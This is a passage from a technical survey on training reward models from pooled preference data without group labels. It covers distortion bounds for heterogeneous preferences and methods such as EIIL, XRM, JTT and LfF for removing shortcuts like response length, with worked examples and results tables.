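GALA did better than all of these, averaging 73.6 on the realistic datasets. Most of its lead over ordinary training came from one dataset, a graph version of the coloured digits, where it scored 68.9 against 21.6. Over the other seven, its average lead was about 2 points. A good assumption can therefore help a great deal on data that fit it. However, the synthetic experiments varied how strongly each part of the graph correlated with the label and, unlike the digit experiment, did not swap which part was stable.

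### When people disagree

When people want different things, a pool can also hide how much they care.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. People choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, with the difference in utility multiplied by a number b, so a larger b makes choices follow utilities more reliably. (The paper writes β for b, but here β already stands for the penalty on moving away from the starting model.) They measure a method by its distortion, which is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method achieves half the highest possible average utility.

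If each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b)),

however many people take part, once there are enough possible responses. The bound is 1.08 for b = 1 and 2.53 for b = 5.

The proof uses a population in which every comparison splits evenly. Take b = 5 and many possible responses, one of them special. About 20% of people give the special response a utility of 1 and all others 0. The remaining 80% give the special response 0 and all others 0.1. When someone compares the special response with another, the first group almost always chooses it and the second group chooses it about 38% of the time, which averages to exactly 50% across the population. Any two ordinary responses also split evenly, because each person gives them the same utility. But the average utility of the special response is 0.20, and that of every other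 response is 0.08. The data would look the same whichever response were special, so no method can find it except by luck. Similarly, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) constructs a mixed population whose comparisons have the same distribution as those of people with no preferences.

Ordinary reward learning makes this problem worse by giving less weight to people with strong preferences. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of people slightly prefer one option, with a utility difference of 1, and 30% strongly prefer the other, with a difference of M. The majority's option gives lower average utility once M exceeds about 2.3, but the reward model still favours it, however large M becomes. A person can at most choose the same option every time, so beyond some point a stronger preference barely changes the data.

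Aouad and colleagues prove that if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the option with the higher average utility wins more than half of the comparisons. Under this assumption, one comparison per person is enough to recover the order of the options, but not how far apart their average utilities are. The coin-toss population breaks the assumption because a few people have strong preferences and many have weak opposing ones. In a simulation that did not impose symmetry, Aouad and colleagues' method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%.

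Asking each person more than once also helps. If everyone in the coin-toss population compared the special response with the same ordinary one twice, independently, their two answers would match 62% of the time, compared with 50% for two ordinary responses, so the special response would stand out. Aiyer and Shao (2026) prove in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that the number of repeats needed for each person and task grows only with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility to be detected, and that no method can do better. But people rarely repeat comparisons. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average. And if the pool doesn't record who made each choice, no one can match up any repeats it contains.

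### What one comparison per person allows a group

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove that the lower bound of Gölz and colleagues applies separately to any named group, even when group membership is recorded. With b = 5, no algorithm can guarantee a group more than about 40% of the average utility that the best fixed policy would give it. This holds for any number of comparisons, even if the algorithm chooses which pair of responses to show each person.

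The result assumes that each person gives one comparison and chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule with the same b, and that there are many possible responses. Most importantly, it assumes that nothing the algorithm can observe about people is related to what they want. The bound is for the worst population that meets these assumptions, so a real group may be much easier to serve.

Brodkey and colleagues also give an algorithm that reaches the bound for every named group at once as the data grow, even when the groups overlap. It must know each person's groups both in training and when the model is in use. A group's distortion approaches 1 if its members share a favourite response and the limit on moving away from the starting model allows it. A group label is therefore useful to the extent that it predicts what people want. If the pooled data lack such labels, the algorithm can protect only the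 population as a whole.

The researchers tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, simulating one comparison per person and using held-out ratings to measure each group's results. The average distortion for the worst-served of six groups was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that offers everyone the same mixture of coffees and 1.12 for choosing a coffee at random. The single-mixture method increased average satisfaction at the expense of some groups. The researchers chose the groups by judgement after looking at a reserved tenth of the ratings, so the gain may be smaller for groups chosen with less knowledge.

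### What each family assumes instead

Methods for pooled data must replace the missing labels with an assumption, and the two-worlds example shows what each assumption does.

Methods that infer environments usually start with a reference model and split the data according to its errors. If the reference model follows length, length agrees with the preference labels 100% of the time in one part and 0% in the other, while quality agrees 80% of the time in both, so the method keeps quality. If the reference model follows quality, the method keeps length instead. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) proves, for a simple case with binary features, that a reference model produces the most informative environments when it relies only on the shortcut. A reference model that follows length is therefore the right choice if quality is the pattern that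 holds elsewhere, but we can't determine from the pooled data whether it is.

Methods that upweight errors depend on the reference model in a similar way. A reference model that follows length misranks 20% of the comparisons. Giving those comparisons four times the weight makes length useless as a guide and leaves quality at 80% accuracy. But in a fifth of the misranked comparisons, quality also disagrees with the choice, and some may be mistakes by the rater.

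Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) without groups needs no reference model. It trains against the worst distribution within a distance ρ of the pool, which works if the data the model is later used on lie within that distance. But a source where length agrees with the preference label only 10% of the time is exactly as far from the pool as one where quality agrees only 10% of the time. Any ρ large enough to cover the failure of length therefore also covers the failure of quality, and training against both gives the model no basis for relying on one over the other.

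| Family | What it assumes in place of labels | How it fails when the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring environments | The reference model leans on the shortcut | It treats the stable feature as a shortcut and discards it |
| Upweighting errors | The reference model's errors mark the neglected group | It gives extra weight to rating mistakes, or to cases where the stable feature misleads |
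| Reweighting adversarially (DRO) | Deployment data lie within a stated distance of the training data | It leaves the model exposed if the distance is too small, and makes it distrust useful features if the distance is too large |

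## How do methods that infer environments work?

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) introduced EIIL, the best-known method that infers environments. Most later methods change one of its steps.

### EIIL step by step

EIIL begins with ordinary training on the pool. The resulting reference model then stays fixed.

The second step looks for the split on which the reference model seems least invariant. Each example i has a probability q_i of belonging to environment 1 and a probability 1 − q_i of belonging to environment 2. The risk in environment 1 is

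R₁(w) = (1/N) × Σ q_i × loss(w × s_i, y_i),

where N is the number of examples in the pool, s_i is the reference model's score for example i, y_i is the label, and w is the multiplier from the IRM penalty. R₂ is the same with 1 − q_i in place of q_i. EIIL adjusts the probabilities to maximise

|dR₁/dw| + |dR₂/dw|, measured at w = 1.

IRM changes the model to make these slopes small. EIIL leaves the model alone and changes the environments to make them large.

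In the third step, EIIL randomly assigns each example to an environment according to its q_i, discards the reference model, and trains a new model from scratch on the two environments.

Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model relies only on a binary shortcut, the most revealing split puts the examples where the shortcut agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. These inferred environments can differ more than the real ones do. In Colored MNIST, the coloured digits from the previous section, colour would match the label 0% of the time in one inferred environment and 100% in the other, compared with 80% and 90% in the real ones.

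The sharper contrast seems to have helped. On test data where colour usually misleads, ordinary training scored 13.8%, IRM with the original environment labels 65.5%, and EIIL 68.4% without them. The ceiling was 75% because a quarter of the labels are wrong. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs from Sagawa and colleagues, EIIL with Group DRO as its last step raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.9%. Group DRO with the true group labels reached 84.6%. The reference model was trained for only one pass over the data. Longer training gave worse environments, probably because networks learn the background first and more about the birds later.

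### What EIIL would do to comparisons

Creager and colleagues worked with classifiers, not preference data, so the following calculation for comparisons is new, though it follows directly from their formula.

With the multiplier w, the Bradley–Terry loss on one comparison is −log σ(wΔ). Its slope at w = 1 is

g = −Δ × σ(−Δ).

If the reference model ranks the comparison correctly, Δ is positive and g is negative, because larger margins would reduce the loss. If the model misranks the comparison, g is positive. Each environment's slope is the sum of its comparisons' g values divided by N. The two slopes are furthest from zero when one environment contains all the misranked comparisons and the other contains all the correctly ranked ones, because mixing the two kinds makes positive and negative g values cancel.

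So for a reward model, EIIL's search amounts to sorting comparisons by whether the reference model got them right. The exceptions are comparisons whose margins are near zero or very large and positive. Their g values are tiny, so which environment they are assigned to barely affects the objective.

In the 1,000 comparisons from the first section, the longer response won 900 times. A reference model that uses only length gives the longer response a margin of 2.2 in every pair, so g is −0.22 for each of the 900 correctly ranked comparisons and +1.98 for each of the 100 misranked ones. Splitting the comparisons into these two groups gives slopes of −0.20 and +0.20. Splitting them by the real sources A and B, where the longer response won 95% and 85% of the time, gives slopes of only −0.055 and +0.055. These are half the values in the first section because EIIL divides by the size of the whole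 pool. The quality signal agrees with the choice 80% of the time in both the correctly ranked and misranked groups, so IRM would keep it and drop length, as in the previous section.

A developer can therefore skip the search and split the data by error. Creager and colleagues did this for their largest dataset, and a similar shortcut on Colored MNIST scored 69.0%, about the same as the full search.

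The reference model also has to misrank some of its training comparisons. If it made enough passes over the data to memorise the exceptions to the shortcut, it would misrank few comparisons, and the second environment would be nearly empty.

The reference model must also have learned something. Creager and colleagues chose the reference model for their largest dataset, online comments labelled toxic or not, by its effect on worst-group accuracy in held-out data. They selected a constant classifier, which gives every comment the same answer, so splitting by its errors just separates the toxic comments from the rest. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, but the gain came from balancing the two classes, not from discovering anything about the groups that the comments mention. Comparisons don't have classes to balance in this way, and a constant reward model gives every comparison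 a margin of zero, so it provides no basis for a split.

### Wrong labels in the inferred environments

Splitting by error also puts most rating mistakes in the same environment as the neglected cases. Suppose the longer response is better in 900 of 1,000 comparisons, and raters choose the wrong response in a random 10% of cases. A reference model that always prefers the longer response will disagree with the raters in 180 comparisons. In 90 of them the shorter response really was better, and in the other 90 the rater made a mistake.

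Quality agrees with the recorded choice in only half of those 180 comparisons, but in 810 (99%) of the other 820. An invariance penalty would therefore treat quality as unstable, even though higher quality always marks the better response.

EIIL's success on Colored MNIST is not evidence that the method tolerates careless raters, even though 25% of the dataset's labels are wrong. The dataset's designers flipped the labels first and then chose colours to match the flipped labels. Whether the colour matches the recorded label is therefore independent of whether that label is wrong, and shape agrees with the label about 75% of the time in both inferred environments. In preference data, by contrast, the responses' lengths are already fixed when a rater makes a mistake.

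### When the reference model has learned the right feature

EIIL also fails if the reference model relies on the feature that still predicts the label in other environments. Creager and colleagues showed this by varying the share of wrong labels in Colored MNIST while keeping colour matched to the label 85% of the time. With more than 20% wrong labels, colour was clearly the better predictor, the reference model learned it, and EIIL matched or beat IRM with environment labels. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL did worse than IRM but better than ordinary training. Below 10%, shape was the better predictor, and ordinary training learned it. EIIL then split the data by whether shape predicted the label correctly, and performed badly.

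A reference model programmed to look only at colour worked at every noise level, so the failures came from the learned reference model, not the steps after it. Most later methods try to get a better reference model.

### Training both stages together

EDNIL (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2023, *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*) updates the inferred environments while training the invariant model. Creager and colleagues had tried alternating between inferring environments and training the model, but found no benefit. EDNIL differs by adding terms to control what the split into environments can depend on.

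Its splitting network has a shared body and a separate output, or head, for each environment. An example's probability of belonging to environment e is proportional to

exp(−loss of head e / τ),

where a smaller τ makes the assignment more decisive. Each example thus goes mainly to the head that predicts it best, and training pushes the heads apart. In the digit task, one head could learn that a colour means one label and the other head that it means the opposite.

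The first extra term stops the environments from matching the labels. The second penalises differences in the invariant model's average loss between environments, because such a difference probably means the split is dividing the data by a stable feature.

Both terms improved EDNIL's score in a test on census records. The researchers made race and sex predict income in the training data, then reversed the relationship in the test data. EDNIL scored 77.5% on the reversed data. Without the first term it scored 41.3%, about the same as ordinary training, and without the second it scored 72.5%.

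Huang and colleagues tuned every method on held-out data that resembled the training data, with no group labels. The last column in this table shows results for IRM with environments that the researchers built using their knowledge of the shortcut.

| Accuracy in the worst case | Ordinary training | EIIL | EDNIL | IRM, ideal environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, 20% wrong labels | 21.7% | 63.1% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
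| Waterbirds | 72.8% | 68.6% | 78.6% | 83.2% |
| Sentence pairs | 52.6% | 51.7% | 54.5% | 56.9% |

EDNIL matched the performance of ideal environments on the digit task. The sentence task is closer to preference data because its shortcut arose naturally when people wrote the sentences. On that task, EDNIL added about two points, while ideal environments would have added only about four.

EIIL did worse than ordinary training on both realistic tasks, partly because choosing a reference model by ordinary validation can select the wrong one. On Waterbirds, EIIL had a validation score of 95.8% with a reference model trained for 500 steps and 94.7% with one trained for 100 steps, but it did much better on the hardest group with the 100-step model.

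EDNIL is less sensitive to its starting point and works with more heads than it needs, because the extra ones go unused. The EDNIL paper warns that real data may not follow the causal structure the method assumes.

### Biasing the reference model on purpose

A developer can also make the reference model depend on the shortcut more than ordinary training would. One way is to replace the usual loss with generalised cross-entropy,

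(1 − p^k) / k,

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label and k is between 0 and 1. This multiplies each example's usual gradient by p^k, so the model learns less from examples it gets wrong.

For comparisons, p is σ(Δ). With k = 0.7, a comparison with a margin of −2.2 has only about twice the gradient of one with a margin of +2.2, instead of nine times, so exceptions do less to correct the shortcut. The developer can strengthen the effect by training the reference model only on the examples that are currently easy for it and updating that set after each pass, which gives the model little chance to memorise the exceptions.

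The right value of k is hard to know in advance. Creager and colleagues tried this loss on Colored MNIST as part of LfF, which reweights examples instead of inferring environments. With k = 0.7, the final model scored 90.0% on the test data but only 15.0% on the training data, because it had learned to predict the opposite of what colour suggested, which happened to work well on the test data.

### Finding environments from cross-mistakes

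XRM (cross-risk minimisation) gives the strongest results of these methods when no group labels are available. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Discovering Environments with XRM* because earlier methods needed group labels to decide when to stop training their first model. On Waterbirds, the best of those methods reached 79% worst-group accuracy if that model stopped training at the right moment and 68% if it did not.

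XRM splits the training data into random halves and trains two identical networks, one on each half. Each example is then new to one of the networks, so that network can't hide its reliance on the shortcut by memorising the example.

The twins also change each other's labels. If the twin that has not trained on an example confidently predicts a different label, XRM may replace the recorded label with that prediction. With two classes, the probability of replacement is 2p − 1, where p is the twin's confidence, so a prediction made with 95% confidence replaces the label 90% of the time. The other twin then trains on the changed label. Shortcuts tend to be easy to learn, so early confident mistakes usually come from them, and copying those mistakes makes both twins rely on the shortcut more. For preference data, the equivalent would be to swap the chosen and rejected responses.

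After training, XRM puts an example in one environment if either twin gets its original label wrong and in the other if both get it right. It chooses settings such as the learning rate by picking the pair of twins with the most changed labels. The procedure takes about as long as one ordinary training run.

Pezeshki and colleagues then trained a new model on these environments with Group DRO. The table compares its worst-group accuracy with that of other methods.

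| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | Celebrity faces | Sentence pairs | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| EIIL | For tuning | 78.7% | 77.8% | 70.0% | 67.0% |
| EIIL | None | 64.5% | 41.7% | 64.7% | not reported |
| XRM with Group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% |
| Group DRO | For training and tuning | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |

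Without group labels for tuning, EIIL dropped 14 points on Waterbirds and 36 on the face dataset, and did worse than ordinary training on all three datasets. XRM averaged 80.4% over the four datasets, almost the same as Group DRO with human labels. BAM, a method that gives errors more weight, did about as well, averaging 79.8%.

Across a wider set of seven datasets, XRM's environments averaged 78.1% and human labels 70.1%, but the gap comes entirely from a version of the coloured digits on which the human labels were useless. On the other six, human labels averaged 80.1% and XRM 79.5%. XRM's environments also don't suit every second stage. When the researchers balanced the groups in the online comments by discarding examples instead of using Group DRO, worst-group accuracy was 44.6% with XRM's environments and 71.1% with human labels.

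XRM still relies on the assumption that the feature it finds first is the wrong one. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this assumption on the two versions of the digit task from the previous section and on two more versions in which shape was the better predictor.

| Match with label in the pool | Stable feature | Ordinary training | XRM with Group DRO | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Shape | 37% | 71% | 75% |
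| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Colour | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Shape | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Colour | 75% | 40% | 75% |

XRM does well whenever shape is stable, even when shape is the better predictor, which is where EIIL failed. EIIL's success depends on which feature predicts better, whereas XRM's depends on which is easier to learn. When the easier feature is the stable one, XRM does much worse than ordinary training. The impossibility result in the previous section implies that nothing in the pool shows whether the easier feature is stable.

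For reward models, the assumption is plausible for length and formatting, which are easier to detect than a factual error. It is less plausible for a feature like refusal, which is also easy to detect but may be what makes a response better or worse.

Confident mistakes on unseen examples may also mean that the labels are wrong. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a method for cleaning noisy data uses nearly the same signal to detect wrong labels.

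Other methods infer environments from a trained model's internal representations instead of its errors. *Invariant Learning with Annotation-Free Environments* (Le, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024) reports results comparable to those of methods that use environment labels, but only on Colored MNIST.

### ProME and its selection step

ProME (Wang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) is the most recent of these methods and reports the highest accuracy, but it uses more information. It first trains a network briefly in the ordinary way, then averages the network's internal representations of each class to get a prototype for that class. An example's prototype margin is its similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the other class's. ProME puts the half of the data with the lowest margins in one environment and the rest in the other, then continues training the same network with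 penalties for differences between the two environments.

Splitting at the median avoids a tiny environment but weakens the contrast between the two environments. If the low-margin half of the 1,000 comparisons contains all 100 in which the shorter response won, length agrees with the choice 80% of the time in that half and 100% in the other. A split by error would give 0% and 100%.

ProME saves several versions of the network during training. For each one, it refits only the last layer, using validation data with group labels and giving every group equal weight. It keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy after refitting. Accuracy before refitting is a poor guide to accuracy afterwards, because a network can learn useful features and still combine them badly. On the celebrity faces, choosing among several refitted versions gave 89.3%, compared with 86.9% for refitting a single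 one.

ProME scored 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on the faces and 78.7% on the online comments. Its average of 87.0% was 3.1 points above that of the best earlier method that used validation labels in the same way, but the figures for earlier methods come from their own papers, not from matched runs.

The inferred environments seem to contribute little to this. Wang, Li and colleagues compared four variants on Waterbirds, changing how they split the data or removing the invariance penalties.

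| Variant on Waterbirds | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype margins from the network in training | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Losses in place of margins | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| Prototype margins, no invariance penalties | 73.0% | 90.7% |
| Prototype margins from a separate, frozen network | 69.0% | 90.6% |

The variants differed by 12 points before the repair and by little more than one afterwards, which is within the variation between runs. Removing the penalties made no real difference to the final result. On the online comments, where ProME has its biggest lead over earlier methods, the gap between variants shrank from 10 points to 0.3. A developer with enough group-labelled validation data for the repair may therefore gain almost nothing from inferring environments first. ProME's selection step also requires such data, so a developer who lacks it can't use that step.

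### Two shortcuts and one split

So far there has been only one shortcut to remove. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, show that two environments may be too few when there are more. They propose two conditions that inferred environments must meet:

- Falsity exposure: no shortcut, and nothing computed from the shortcuts, may predict the label equally well in every environment, unless it doesn't predict the label at all.
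- Label balance: the proportions of the labels must be the same in every environment.

They prove that splitting by error can violate the first condition even with a perfect reference model. This happens, for example, if the quality signal in the 1,000 comparisons is replaced with a second shortcut, such as formatting, that agrees with the choice 80% of the time. The reference model learns both shortcuts but relies on length when they conflict, because length is the stronger one, so its errors are the 100 comparisons in which length disagrees with the choice. Formatting agrees with the choice in 80% of those comparisons and 80% of the rest. It therefore looks stable, and IRM keeps it for the same reason it kept quality.

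Verhoeven and colleagues found that real reward models learn several shortcuts at once, so splitting the data once by error would mainly reveal the strongest one.

The second condition is easier to meet with comparisons than with ordinary classes. On a sentence-pair task, Chen, Xiong and colleagues found that EIIL's environments had very different label proportions. The first environment had 2.87 examples of one label for each example of the other, and the second had 0.17. In a comparison, the label only records whether the first or the second response won. Swapping the order changes the label but not the margin, so if the order is random, a split by error leaves both labels equally common in each environment.

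Their own method, SCILL, creates many groups instead of two. It sorts examples by the reference model's prediction and keeps dividing them until, within each group, that prediction no longer helps to predict the label. It then reweights the examples so that the labels have the same proportions in every group. For comparisons, this would mean grouping pairs by how strongly the reference model predicts that one response will be preferred, and weighting them so that this prediction is correct half the time in each group. This removes the signal from all the shortcuts the reference model relies on at once, along with any signal about quality that the model has learned.

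One test used digits with two shortcuts, a colour and a small patch. With IRM as the second stage, and settings chosen on data resembling the training data, EIIL scored 50.6%, the same as ordinary training, and SCILL scored 62.5%, out of a best possible 75%. Splitting the examples by error using the true shortcuts instead of a reference model gave 50.7%, so a better reference model would not have raised EIIL's score much. On the sentence pairs, where test examples break a link between shared words and the label, ordinary training scored 64.9%, EIIL 65.4% and SCILL 69.1%. SCILL's proof assumes that the stable features and the shortcuts are independent given the label, which rating mistakes of the kind described above would violate.

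### Satisfying the penalty with the wrong model

Even good environments don't guarantee a good model. Creager and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, on some nonlinear problems, models that aren't invariant can also minimise the IRM penalty.

The formula for g shows two simple cases in which a reward model incurs little or no penalty. A model that scores every response the same has margins of zero, so every g and the penalty are zero. The ordinary loss discourages this solution, but a heavy penalty encourages it. A network that has memorised its training data may have a margin of 10 on every comparison. Each g is then about −0.0005, so the penalty almost vanishes in any environment, whatever features the network uses on new comparisons. Sagawa and colleagues found that a perfect fit weakens Group DRO in the same way.

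The penalty may also contribute less than the theory suggests. On their version of the census task, Creager and colleagues scored 79.8% with the full method and 17.6% when they applied IRM to random environments. With EIIL's environments and no penalty, they still scored 69.2%. These figures are optimistic because the researchers tuned on test data, but the differences between them are still informative. The two environments count equally in the training loss whatever their sizes, so each example in the smaller one has more weight, and that extra weight produced most of the improvement on this task.

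## How do methods that upweight errors work?

In the census test above, most of EIIL's improvement came from the extra weight it gave to the smaller environment. A developer can therefore try dropping the environments and the invariance penalty, and giving more weight to the examples a reference model gets wrong. *Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) does this.

### Just Train Twice

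The method has four steps:

1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way for T steps.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong, which form the error set.
3. Repeat each example in the error set λ times, and keep one copy of every other example.
4. Train a second model from scratch on this enlarged dataset.

The second model therefore minimises

λ × (total loss on the error set) + (total loss on the rest),

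which is ordinary training if λ = 1.

As with EIIL, the reference model must stop training before it memorises the exceptions and leaves no errors to upweight. If it stops too early, it gets examples of every kind wrong. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the reference model made 40 to 60 passes over the data, and less well with fewer or more.

The table shows worst-group accuracy as of 2021. Liu and colleagues tuned every method, including ordinary training, on held-out data with group labels, and JTT's gains depend heavily on that tuning.

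| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO, with group labels | λ used by JTT | Reference model's passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 100 | 60 |
| Celebrity faces | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 50 | 1 |
| Sentence pairs | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 6 | 2 |
| Online comments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 6 | 2 |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO. Its average accuracy was 1.5 to 7.6 points below that of ordinary training.

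### What the error set contained

Liu and colleagues then checked which examples JTT had upweighted against the training data's group labels, which JTT had not used. They measured recall, the share of the worst group that was in the error set, and precision, the share of the error set that came from the worst group.

| Dataset | Recall | Precision | Worst group's share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
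| Waterbirds | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% |
| Celebrity faces | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Online comments | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% |

The error set contained most of the neglected examples, but they made up a small part of it. On Waterbirds, the paper's figures imply that more than half of the error set showed waterbirds over water, where the background matches the correct label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model misclassified these images because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so some of JTT's gain came from balancing the two classes.

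This seems to explain even more of the gain on the online comments. Toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, and this ratio barely changed with the identity a comment mentioned, so JTT was in effect upweighting toxic comments in general. Liu and colleagues note that just balancing the two labels does about as well on this dataset as Group DRO.

JTT's worst-group accuracy depended little on which individual examples it upweighted. It was still 86.0% when the researchers replaced each example in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group. The error set did need to stay fixed for long enough. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when they rebuilt the set from the second model's errors every 10 passes, and 88.6% when they rebuilt it every 50.

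### From examples to comparisons

JTT was designed for classifiers but is easy to adapt to comparisons. The error set becomes the comparisons that the first reward model misranks (those with a negative margin), and the second reward model trains on a dataset that repeats each of them λ times.

Some of JTT's gains come from boosting a rare class, but preference comparisons have no rare class because both orderings of a pair carry the same information. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) points out that the sentence-pair dataset is the only one of the four with balanced classes. It is therefore the best guide to what JTT might do for a reward model. JTT closed only 48% of the gap to Group DRO on this dataset, its lowest share on any of the four.

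The 1,000 comparisons from the first section, sorted here by length and quality, show how the method would work when it goes well.

| | Quality agrees with the choice | Quality disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response chosen | 720 | 180 |
| Shorter response chosen | 80 | 20 |

A reference model that scores by length misranks exactly the 100 comparisons in the bottom row. Length and quality conflict in 260 comparisons, and these determine what the second model learns. Length predicts the winner in 180 of them and quality in the other 80, so ordinary training produces a model that ranks by length. JTT counts each of those 80 λ times, so the second model ranks by quality once λ exceeds 2.25. Accuracy on the comparisons where the shorter response won then rises from 0% to 80%. At λ = 9, length has no predictive value, the same balance that Group DRO reached using labels.

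If λ exceeds 36, the 20 comparisons in which both signals were wrong outweigh the 720 in which both were right, and the second model prefers the shorter response whatever its quality. The values of 50 and 100 that Liu and colleagues chose for images would both be too large here.

Real preference data would need a much smaller λ. If the longer response wins 60% of comparisons, as in the open datasets discussed earlier, a reference model that uses only length misranks 40% of them, and λ = 1.5 is enough to cancel the shortcut. But ordinary training might not produce a reference model that uses only length. If a network can detect quality well enough to predict 80% of the choices, it will follow quality over length, and its errors will be the comparisons in which quality disagrees with the choice. Repeating those comparisons four times would make quality useless to the second model. Stopping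 the reference model's training early avoids this only if the network learns length before quality.

### How biased must the first model be?

A real reward model probably falls between these cases. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between length and score in a standard Bradley–Terry reward model. That is strong, but far below the correlation expected from a model that scores by length alone.

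A mixture of this kind can make JTT fail completely. Suppose the reference model follows length in a random half of the 260 conflicts and quality in the other half. It then misranks 40 of the 80 comparisons in which quality was right and 90 of the 180 in which length was right. Repeating these errors increases the 80 and the 180 in the same proportion, so length still outweighs quality however large λ is. In this example, the reference model must follow length in more than 69% of the conflicts for any λ to work.

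In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) deliberately bias the first model. Their method, LfF, is based on the observation that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier to learn than the intended feature. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the digit in 99% of training images. A network trained to recognise the digit scored 50.3% on test images where colour and digit were unrelated. When they trained it to recognise the colour instead, it scored almost 100%, even though the digit predicted the colour in training as well as the colour had predicted the digit.

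LfF trains two models at the same time. The biased model uses the generalised cross-entropy loss described in the previous section, which reduces the influence of examples it gets wrong. The corrected model uses the ordinary loss, with each example weighted by

biased model's loss / (biased model's loss + corrected model's loss).

The weight is close to 1 if only the biased model does poorly on the example, and close to 0 if only the corrected model does.

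For the 1,000 comparisons, suppose that at some point in training the biased model uses only length and the corrected model only quality, each with its best margin. The weights are then as follows:

| | Quality agrees with the choice | Quality disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response chosen | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Shorter response chosen | 0.91 | 0.59 |

Where quality and length conflict, the comparisons that favor quality now have a total weight of 73 and those that favor length only 11, so the corrected model keeps following quality. LfF also gives less weight to a comparison that both models misrank (0.59) than to one that only the biased model misranks (0.91), whereas JTT would weight them equally.

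On the coloured digits, LfF helped only when its first model was deliberately biased. It raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0%, but accuracy was 49.9% when Nam and colleagues trained the first model with the ordinary loss instead. That model had partly learned the digits as well as the colours, much like the mixed reference model above.

LfF's advantage was smaller on some of the datasets that Liu and colleagues used. It beat ordinary training by 30 points on the faces, but by only 5.4 on Waterbirds, 2.3 on the sentence pairs and 1.4 on the online comments. JTT did better than LfF on all four datasets.

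Two papers apply a biased partner model to preference data. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) trains a main reward model of about 7 billion parameters alongside a "bias-only" model of 560 million, and fits their combined output to the comparisons. The small model learns about three times as fast, which is meant to make it absorb the effect of length so that the main model learns what people want. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a lightweight model to fit the relation between length and score directly. Both methods rely on knowing that length is the shortcut, which JTT and LfF do not require.

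### Retraining only the last layer

JTT takes a lot of compute because tuning T and λ means training whole networks repeatedly. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski et al., 2023) keeps the first network and retrains only its last layer. The method, AFR, trains the network to convergence on 80% of the data and measures its errors on the other 20%. As in XRM, the network can't have memorised examples it has never seen, so training doesn't need to stop early.

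AFR then retrains the last layer on the held-out 20%, giving each example a weight proportional to

exp(−γ p),

where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label and γ sets how strongly errors count. A further factor balances the classes, and a penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one. For comparisons, p is σ(Δ) and the class factor drops out. A length-only reward model gives p = 0.9 when the longer response won and p = 0.1 when the shorter one did, so γ = 2.75 produces the ninefold weighting that cancels length.

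Retraining the last layer with AFR added about 6% to ordinary training time, while JTT added 205%. But like ProME's refitting step, AFR can only recombine features the network has already learned.

The weights also matter, since training only a small classifier on a frozen model can lower worst-group accuracy without them. In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré (2022) trained a linear classifier with the ordinary loss on the frozen features of CLIP, a model that links images with text. Worst-group accuracy on the celebrity faces fell from 74.0% for CLIP without further training to 11.9% with the classifier.

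*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces MARLA, the most recent method of this type. MARLA uses the same kind of weights as AFR, finds the few directions in the network's internal features along which the heavily weighted examples vary most, and corrects the network's output only along those directions. This restriction raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 82.0% to 90.1%.

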